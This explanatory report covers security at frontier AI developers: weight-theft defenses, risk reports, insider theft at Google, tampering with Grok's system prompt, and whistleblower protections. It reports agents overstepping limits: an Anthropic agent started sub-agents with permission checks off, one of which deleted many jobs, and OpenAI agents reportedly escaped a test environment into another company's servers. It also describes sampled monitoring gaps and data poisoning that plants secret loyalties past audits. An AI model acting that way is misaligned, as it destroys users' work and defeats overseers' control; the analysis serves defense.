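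The company can deal with part of this by separating the two kinds of traffic. Answers go out through a channel that carries only short pieces of text and checks them, while a much lower cap applies to all other traffic on the machines that hold the weights. The answer channel then becomes the obvious target. The cap also has to cover all copies of the model together, or the company has to make sure that nobody can control many of them at once. A popular model runs on many machines in several data centers, and if each has its own cap of 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls 100 of them can take a different piece of the file from each and have all of it in less than a day.

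Research servers don't serve customers, so they can run under a far lower cap, such as the one RAND suggests for SL3.

### From fixed levels to published reports

Anthropic replaced the system of thresholds in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). When it introduced the new version, Anthropic explained that the thresholds had been much vaguer in practice than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell definitively whether they had crossed it.

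The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap for its safety work and regular risk reports, and it sets rules for when outsiders review those reports. Its recommendations for the whole industry are in a separate chapter. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has the same structure, with the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic kept the protections when it dropped the thresholds. Its first risk report, from February 2026, still describes ASL-3 protection and has a separate section on weight security.

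Under the old policy, Anthropic stated in advance which protections a dangerous model required, so critics could ask whether it had met each requirement. In a risk report, Anthropic instead describes the protections it has and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can be more candid in this format, because it can admit a gap without admitting that it broke a promise, but it is under less pressure to close the gap by a given date.

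### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, rates four kinds of risk, none of them above "low". Theft of the weights is not one of the four, but an appendix discusses it. According to a summary of that appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections still cover criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate espionage, while sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

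The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- lists of approved software
- physical security keys
- checks on which devices may connect
- limits on where in the cloud files may be stored
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- separation of the network into zones
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations

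Eight of the ten measures were already in the May 2025 report under nearly the same names. The other two, the hourly login and the check on network locations, look like stricter forms of controls that Anthropic also had then. The company may have improved all ten a great deal in fifteen months, but the list doesn't show it. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the measures, and the public version doesn't identify which six, so a reader can't tell whether the egress limits are still preliminary or whether some staff can skip the second approval. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold the caveats, since a public list of weak points would help a thief, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the measures work.

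Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And the company is closing the easier ways to misuse or copy its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. This third reason implies that a developer should protect its weights better whenever it tightens the rules for its customers.

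The report also describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff and AI agents. Automated monitors review internal use after the fact, but one checks only a sample of most traffic. It checks 25 percent of the consequential actions that agents take in common coding tools, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. If the sampling is random, a monitor with a 0.2 percent rate would have about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious actions by an agent. A second monitor covers some of the same traffic at higher rates, so the true chance may be higher.

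In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored or logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs running there. The incident came to light when staff noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines.

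This case is relevant to protecting the weights, although nobody stole anything. Two-party authorization and approved-software lists are based on the assumption that each action comes from a person or from a program a person has approved. An agent works with an employee's permissions, much faster than the employee could and sometimes with nobody watching. Earlier in the year, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

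Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as having no current plans to externally release the strongest model in the report. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. It therefore has to decide how much protection the model needs while knowing less about what a thief would gain by stealing it.

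Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the main developers' safety documents, came away with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found some of the disclosures alarming but pointed out that the company had not been obliged to make them. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and did not expect the company to report them all. Outsiders comparing developers should remember that a company that publishes its failures can easily look worse than one that has the same failures but doesn't disclose them.

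### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table describes the versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Developer | What sets the level of protection | What the company says about protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2026, its own risk reports | Names ten controls and the attackers it can't stop |
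| OpenAI (April 2025) | Whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Lists kinds of control, such as layered defenses, access management and outside audits; sets no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The particular dangerous capability a model reaches | Recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, the highest for models that could automate AI research |

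Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind sets its targets on a scale that someone else designed, so its goals are the easiest to compare with an outside rating, although its framework leaves the choice of measures open. OpenAI's list is closer to a description of good practice and doesn't identify which attackers the company expects to stop. Anthropic is the most specific about its limits. None of these documents would let an outsider check that a control works.

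### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

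Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what she said defending against China requires. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, criticized the companies for spending too little on security given what they say about the dangers of AI. She thought they could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

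Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterized and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection to a precise rating, because RAND's own benchmark for SL3 calls for a test with inside access, and nobody can run that test from public documents and interviews. The missing access could have made the rating either too low or too high. Outside reviewers may overlook defenses that the company keeps secret, as well as a forgotten copy of the weights or an old security exception.

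The objection matters less for the main finding, because Anthropic had already written in August that it could not stop the most capable state attackers. The two sides disagree only about whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it. Anthropic's own documents suggest that the rating is plausible, because SL3 requires protection against insiders and Anthropic leaves out those with the most access. OpenAI is harder to assess because it has published no comparable statement about the attackers it can't stop.

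The ratings also barely cover secrets other than the weights. In October 2026 friendly hackers used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use for daily work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of that period and noted that OpenAI relies on Slack too. A company's messages may contain training methods, security plans and unpublished research. By December, both companies' unpublished research included weaknesses they had found in encryption now in use. A foreign intelligence service would want those findings whether or not it could also get a model.

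Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material. She acknowledged that these measures could slow model development. She also wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

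## The Google trade-secrets theft and the vetting of staff

Anthropic's standard does not cover the insiders with the most access because they are so hard to stop. Linwei Ding had that kind of access at Google, which hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains AI models. His job entitled him to read the data centers' confidential designs, and in January 2026 a federal jury found that he had stolen some of those designs. He took no model weights and did not need to hack anything.

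Most of the details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives the prosecutors' version of events. The jury's verdict confirms the theft but not every step in that account.

### How the files left Google

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The files described Google's custom AI chips, a network card it had designed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned about half as many files. The government later counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

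Ding copied text from Google's documents into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A likely reason is that software looking for known confidential files can miss the same text in a new file.

Google had most of the controls one would expect. It required badges at the doors and a second proof of identity at login, and only employees who needed these documents for their work could open them. One system monitored and logged certain data transfers. Another compared badge scans with login locations and alerted the security team if an employee seemed to be in two places at once. Google automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China and required staff to agree not to take outside work that competed with its business.

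Ding passed the login checks because he used his own account and work laptop, and he was authorized to read the documents. Google logged his uploads, but for over a year and a half nobody recognized them as theft. The rule against outside work relied on employees to report it, and Ding did not report his. In June 2022 a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He then spent five months in China, where he met investors for Rongshu, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan.

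An egress limit would hardly have slowed him down. At 100 kilobytes a page, the 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes. RAND's suggested quota for a researcher working with weights is one gigabyte a month. He could have sent everything within two months under that quota, and he spent nearly a year doing it. Two-party authorization is also a poor fit for documents that engineers open every day.

### How Google found out

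Google first noticed something in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during another trip to China. The indictment gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2023 | Ding uploads files from China to a second personal account, and Google detects it within days |
| December 8 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
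| December 14 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7 |
| December 26 | He resigns |
| December 29 | Google learns that he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive; it cuts off his access, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| January 4, 2024 | Google staff collect his work laptop and phone from his home |
| January 6 | FBI agents search his home and seize his devices |

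Google found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one, although the evidence had been in its logs the whole time. The company knew about one unauthorized upload by December 8, which was reason enough to search for others, but it didn't find them until three weeks later, after it learned about Zhisuan.

Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. He had already signed the statement saying he no longer had any copies. The delay mattered because Google would have had a chance to act before the download if it had found the first account on December 8.

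Google also checked camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office. The badge records therefore placed him in California on the day he explained himself to the investigator. The indictment describes the alert for employees who seem to be in two places at once, but does not state whether it went off in December.

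Better screening at hiring would probably not have prevented Ding's thefts, which began three years after he joined, around the time Rongshu was recruiting him. Google needed some way to notice that a trusted employee's circumstances had changed.

### The verdict and the sentence

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. Both crimes involve theft, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one.

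Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he said his product would help China match international levels of computing power. They also cited his message to a Zhisuan chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

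On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His concerns at an earlier hearing were mostly about timing. Courthouse News reported that the uploads had ended by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. The government argued that the download in December was part of the same crime, but Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had presented it to the jury as a theft.

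The courts have established that Ding stole from Google, but not that he did it for China. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Developers ought to worry that a disorganized man who promoted his startup on stage in Beijing went undetected for 19 months, since a trained agent would have been more careful.

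On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count had carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

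In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions, which don't require a criminal conviction, on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). Sanctions can make it harder for a company to profit from stolen technology, but they can't recover it.

### The OpenAI intrusion and the cases of late 2026

Unlike Google, OpenAI did not call in law enforcement after a hacker broke into its internal messaging system in 2023, according to a New York Times report published in July 2024. The hacker read an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken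 no customer data.

The company may have been right about who the hacker was. But a company on its own has little evidence for identifying an intruder, and state hackers often try to look like someone else. If the company had reported the breach, the FBI could have compared the hacker's methods with those in other cases, and might have been better able to warn other developers.

The evidence for the more recent espionage cases varies widely. OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive meeting room in San Francisco around September 30, 2026, and the authorities arrested an employee for allegedly planting it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Bonifacic's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to identify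 the device. The evidence for the find is solid because OpenAI itself announced it, but the arrest doesn't prove who planted the device or who was meant to hear the recordings.

Lotz described a scandal in December 2026 involving a suspected Chinese spy and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that developers train their models on. The suspicion is a reason to investigate, but not evidence that China obtained any of Nvidia's technology. In a separate case, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that a Russian faces charges of stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company with military and intelligence customers. A court could convict him of stalking without finding that he worked for Russia.

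Anthropic disclosed another problem in the documents for its November stock-market listing, saying that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more of them, Constantin reported. Although companies list many possible risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, Anthropic said these attempts had already happened, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors about the facts.

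### What developers have changed

Much of what outsiders know about the response comes from a November 2026 Financial Times article, which Constantin summarized. The article relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps rooms for meeting visitors separate from its private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

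Restricted areas reduce the number of people who can overhear a conversation or hide a microphone. Turnstiles would also have made the trick with Ding's badge more awkward, because his colleague would have had to go through twice. Neither measure prevents theft by someone with authorized access, such as Ding, who stole material from documents he was allowed to read.

The companies have also hired people who know how spies work. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, is on its board. Anthropic has hired former intelligence officers for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and former senator Roy Blunt.

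The internal-risk teams are probably the most useful of these. Google could have found several signs of Ding's plans, including the uploads recorded in a log, his months in China and the Chinese startup he ran, but these signs were in different places. An internal-risk team's job is to put them together and decide when to ask questions. A council of prominent former officials can give good advice and has contacts in Washington, but it can't do this daily work.

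Former officials also lose their access to most classified information when they leave government, so hiring them doesn't replace current warnings from the agencies.

### What a private employer can't do

A commercial background check is much less thorough than the government's investigation for a security clearance, which includes interviews with neighbors and former colleagues and checks against intelligence files. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving job applicants lie-detector tests. After hiring someone, a company can monitor its own laptops and accounts but has little right to look into the person's private life. In Ding's case, the FBI got search warrants for his home and personal accounts.

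Employers also can't discriminate by national origin under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and immigration law bars them from rejecting many green-card holders and refugees for not being citizens. The exceptions are mainly jobs where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. Under export rules, however, showing certain technology, including some chip designs, to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a license first.

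A developer therefore can't decide on its own to bar people born in China from working on its models. It can refuse an applicant who lied about their identity or an outside job, and it can apply strict rules to everyone who handles a particular secret.

### What government could add

The easiest way for the government to help would be to give companies better warnings. Lohn described many American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Intelligence officers could tell them which recruiters and investors are fronts, how these people make contact, and what kinds of employees they look for. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A general warning that China wants AI secrets would add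 little, since the companies already know that.

Some staff need security clearances to receive such details. A company can't issue clearances. A federal agency has to sponsor the person, usually because they need classified information for government work, and the person normally has to be a U.S. citizen. Clearing a few members of the security team would be enough for briefings. They could then act on a warning, for example by looking more closely at a supplier, without telling colleagues why.

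Clearances could also be used to vet people with access to the most sensitive systems. This is practical for a small group. At SL3, RAND limits the ability to copy the weights to at most 20 employees, and the government could investigate 20 people fairly quickly. Clearing everyone who reads design documents would mean investigating thousands and shutting out many researchers who aren't citizens. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, had a top-secret clearance.

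Nuclear power offers a model for vetting staff that falls between a commercial background check and a security clearance. Private companies run American nuclear plants, but federal rules require anyone who will enter sensitive areas unescorted to pass a background investigation, an FBI criminal-record check and a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behavior, which at an AI developer would address the case of an employee who becomes a threat only after three years. The rules cover both citizens and noncitizens. AI developers would probably need new legislation to get the same access to government records.

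The FBI is most useful once a company has a suspect. In Ding's case, agents searched his home eight days after Google discovered the earlier uploads and one day before his flight to Beijing. Google could collect its own laptop but could not seize his personal computer. If a company waits to call the FBI until it has finished its own investigation, the suspect may already have left the country. Developers should therefore agree in advance with the local FBI office on whom to call and which records to preserve.

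### Foreign-born researchers

Many of the people who build American AI models were born abroad, a large number of them in China. Critics worry that tighter vetting will make these people suspects, whatever the written rules. The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 to fight economic espionage, is a precedent. Several of its cases against scientists failed, and the department ended the program in 2022 after complaints that it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

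Suspecting staff because of their nationality is also poor security. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers from countries whose intelligence services target it, and one of them is a thief. Treating them all as suspects would be wrong about 999 people and would miss an American whom one of those services had bribed. If some of the 999 leave for China, it gains their know-how without any theft. Lohn said that American policies that repelled foreign talent had already helped China recruit, and he recommended visas and a welcoming climate for researchers.

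The best reply to the critics is that companies can base controls on access rather than nationality. Google would review the uploads of everyone who can open the chip designs, require them to declare outside jobs and occasionally check their badge records. These rules would apply equally to American employees, and they would have caught Ding because of what he did.

But foreign governments don't put equal pressure on everyone. Lohn noted that China has used both generous offers and coercion to bring AI researchers back. Someone with parents in China is easier to threaten than someone without, through no fault of their own. Even neutral rules can burden some employees more than others. If staff must report foreign travel and contacts, most will fill out a form or two a year, but a researcher from Shanghai may have to report every family visit and phone call.

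A developer can reduce that burden by asking only about contacts that matter, such as job offers, payments and requests for information about work. It can also give employees a confidential way to report pressure and promise that they won't lose their jobs for coming forward. A researcher has a reason to tell the security team about a threat to her family if she expects help, but if she expects to lose her access, she will probably keep the threat secret and be easier to blackmail.

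## The unauthorized changes to Grok and limits on staff power

Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change for what its chatbot, Grok, was telling the public. Linwei Ding had taken documents from Google without altering its systems, but nobody is known to have stolen anything in either Grok incident, so defenses against theft would have done little to help.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

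Grok answers questions on X, the social network Musk also owns. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change millions of answers within minutes, without retraining the model or accessing its weights.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Early on May 14, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about unrelated topics.

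xAI said that a change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not disclose who had made the change or how they had avoided the review. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Musk had often posted about the treatment of white South Africans, so people speculated about who was behind the change, and xAI's statement gave them no way to find out.

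xAI promised three fixes, which The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, tighten its reviews so that no employee could change a prompt alone, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

In July 2025, within two months of the fixes, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after another update. xAI apologized and blamed outdated instructions in code that fed the chatbot. It said the instructions had been live for about 16 hours, which is a long time for a round-the-clock monitoring team to miss or tolerate posts that users could see immediately.

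Publishing the prompts worked somewhat better. Outsiders could read a new line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it. But outsiders can't check that the published prompt matches the one on the live servers, and they may see a change only after it has taken effect.

There is least evidence about the promised reviews. xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, so either the reviewers approved it or the review didn't cover that code. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had put in place, and whether it had followed a different process for the changes that went wrong.

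### How controls would have caught the change

Under separation of duties, no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive task. An engineer who decided to add a political instruction to the prompt could propose the text but would not have permission to put it on the live servers, and the people who can release a prompt can't write one.

Under two-party authorization, the second person has to approve the exact text of the prompt. Otherwise, an engineer could get a harmless version approved and replace it afterwards. The servers also have to enforce the rule by rejecting any prompt that lacks two valid signatures. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone was evidently able to get around it.

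A rough calculation shows how much requiring a second person's approval can help. If 20 people can change the prompt and each has a 1 percent chance of misusing that power in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. The chance that two or more would is under 2 percent, and they would still have to find each other. The benefit is smaller if reviewers approve whatever a colleague sends them, which is common when changes are frequent and nearly always harmless.

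Companies need to act quickly when a chatbot misbehaves at night, but staff could easily use an emergency exception to get around the rule. A safer exception would let one person restore an earlier approved prompt but never write a new one.

Tamper-evident logs make it hard to hide a change afterwards. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

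fingerprint 2 = H(fingerprint 1, entry 2)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if even one letter of the input does. If the engineer deletes the entry for 3 a.m., every later fingerprint is wrong. He could recompute them all, but the latest one would no longer match a copy that the company had stored out of his reach. Investigators can use the log to identify the account that made the change. The log doesn't prevent the change, but the prospect of being identified may deter someone who would otherwise expect to remain anonymous.

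In a staged release, the new prompt goes first to test machines and then to a small share of users. Before any user sees it, an automated test could ask Grok 100 ordinary questions about topics such as sports and cooking. If the new instruction made Grok mention South Africa in just 5 percent of its answers, the chance that at least one test answer would mention it would be over 99 percent. A more careful saboteur would write an instruction that applied only to rare questions, which this test would probably miss.

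An independent auditor can check that these controls work by comparing the live prompt with the last approved one, looking for accounts with more permissions than they need, and trying to push through a harmless change without anyone else's approval. The auditor shouldn't report to the manager who runs the prompt system. If xAI had published an auditor's findings after May, outsiders would have had some evidence about the new review process besides the company's promise.

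These controls would probably have stopped the change in May, if xAI's account of it is right. They would not stop a bad instruction that the company's leaders wanted, because the reviewers would approve it and the log would show an authorized release. Publishing the prompts helps more in that case, because users can at least see what the company has told the model to do.

### Changes inside the model

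A company can read a suspicious prompt and restore the old one in minutes, but changes made in training are harder to find. An insider can add examples to the data used in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack may succeed more often than planting text on the internet, because the insider can study the company's filters. They also suspect that companies vet this data less thoroughly than the text they collect from the web.

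Filtering the data may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI reviewer failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behavior to look for. In another experiment, a model learned both a trigger and the harmful behavior by generalizing from data that contained neither.

An insider could use methods like these to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or organization. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on the first models that researchers built with narrow secret loyalties in order to study them. A narrow loyalty falls between a backdoor and a loyalty that the model acts on in a wide range of situations. Black-box audits, in which testers can question a model but can't look inside it, failed to detect the loyalties.

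The researchers mixed poisoned examples into harmless training data at rates of 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent. Even at the lowest rate, someone who read 100 random examples would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Phantom Transfer shows that the hard part is recognizing it. The experiment is also weak evidence about how well an insider could do the same to a frontier model, because the researchers planted the loyalties in test models.

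If tests on the finished model can miss a secret loyalty, the developer needs a reliable record of what went into it. The developer can extend the controls on Grok's prompt to training data. Two people approve each dataset, and the company records its fingerprint. The training system accepts only data with an approved fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and verifying where each came from at every stage. The machines that serve customers would then run only models with the right signature, which should stop an insider from replacing the real weights with a poisoned set.

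Signatures prove where a file came from, but not whether the approved data was good. An insider who gets a second person to approve poisoned examples will still end up with a properly signed, disloyal model. Investigators can still use the record to trace a suspicious model back to particular datasets and the people who approved them. The record would also help prosecutors, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no case in which a court has applied the main federal hacking law to an employee who subverted a model through access the company had given them.

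### Executives and unreleased models

Two-party approval works only if the second person can refuse. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. They worry that a chief executive or chief technology officer could give a powerful model a secret loyalty, then use the model to shape policy and public opinion or to run agents that serve the executive's own interests. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for unaccountable power inside companies. None involved AI, but in each case people inside the company knew or suspected that something was wrong and the normal checks failed.

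Without altering a model, a chief executive could use the company's strongest unreleased one to plan a lobbying campaign or look for weaknesses in a rival's network. If the model ran without logs, nobody else would know. Anthropic has had an incident involving an employee whose AI use it did not log, and it was noticed only because jobs were missing.

Nobody, whatever their rank, should have an unlogged account. The logs should go to people the chief executive can't dismiss alone, such as a committee of independent directors or an outside auditor. Somebody also has to check for unlogged use. If the machines that can run the model were busy for 1,000 hours in a week and the logs account for 900, the auditor should ask who used the other 100. This check works only if the auditor knows about every machine that holds a copy of the weights, which is another reason to keep few copies.

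Executives have fair objections to a complete record of their conversations with AI models. They discuss mergers, lawsuits and staff problems in those conversations, and the record would be valuable to a spy or a hostile lawyer. The company could encrypt it and require two people from different departments to open it. Automated checks could alert the committee to the few uses that matter most, such as a request to remove a model's safeguards or send agents into another company's systems, without unsealing a conversation about a merger.

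### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Controls on staff can also deter useful warnings. Employees are often the first to notice that a company is taking a risk, and the systems it uses to find leakers can frighten people who have something important to report.

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

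The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design is said to make its reasoning less visible to humans. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal account, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages.

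OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that each fired employee had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

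The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the company's safety committees that they had stayed within their jobs. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed.
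- Wang said the reason she got was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many careful people use them too, and safety researchers have good reasons to be careful. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Its claim that the policies were "clear" is harder to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the company was writing rules for the investigation as it went along. That statement also slightly weakens the researchers' own case, because they can't point to a settled rule that allowed what they did.

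If Wang's account is accurate, the company also failed at basic access control. Her permission to read the mailbox should have expired when the recruiting work ended, as permission to access model weights does at Anthropic. She then could not have opened anything in it by mistake.

Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they can discourage other employees from giving warnings that a security team should want to hear. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats raised this risk in an October 29 letter and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. The letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that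 the tests had to move fast to keep the releases on schedule.

### Where staff can report a danger

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) bar frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and from punishing them for doing so. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

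The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates and pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

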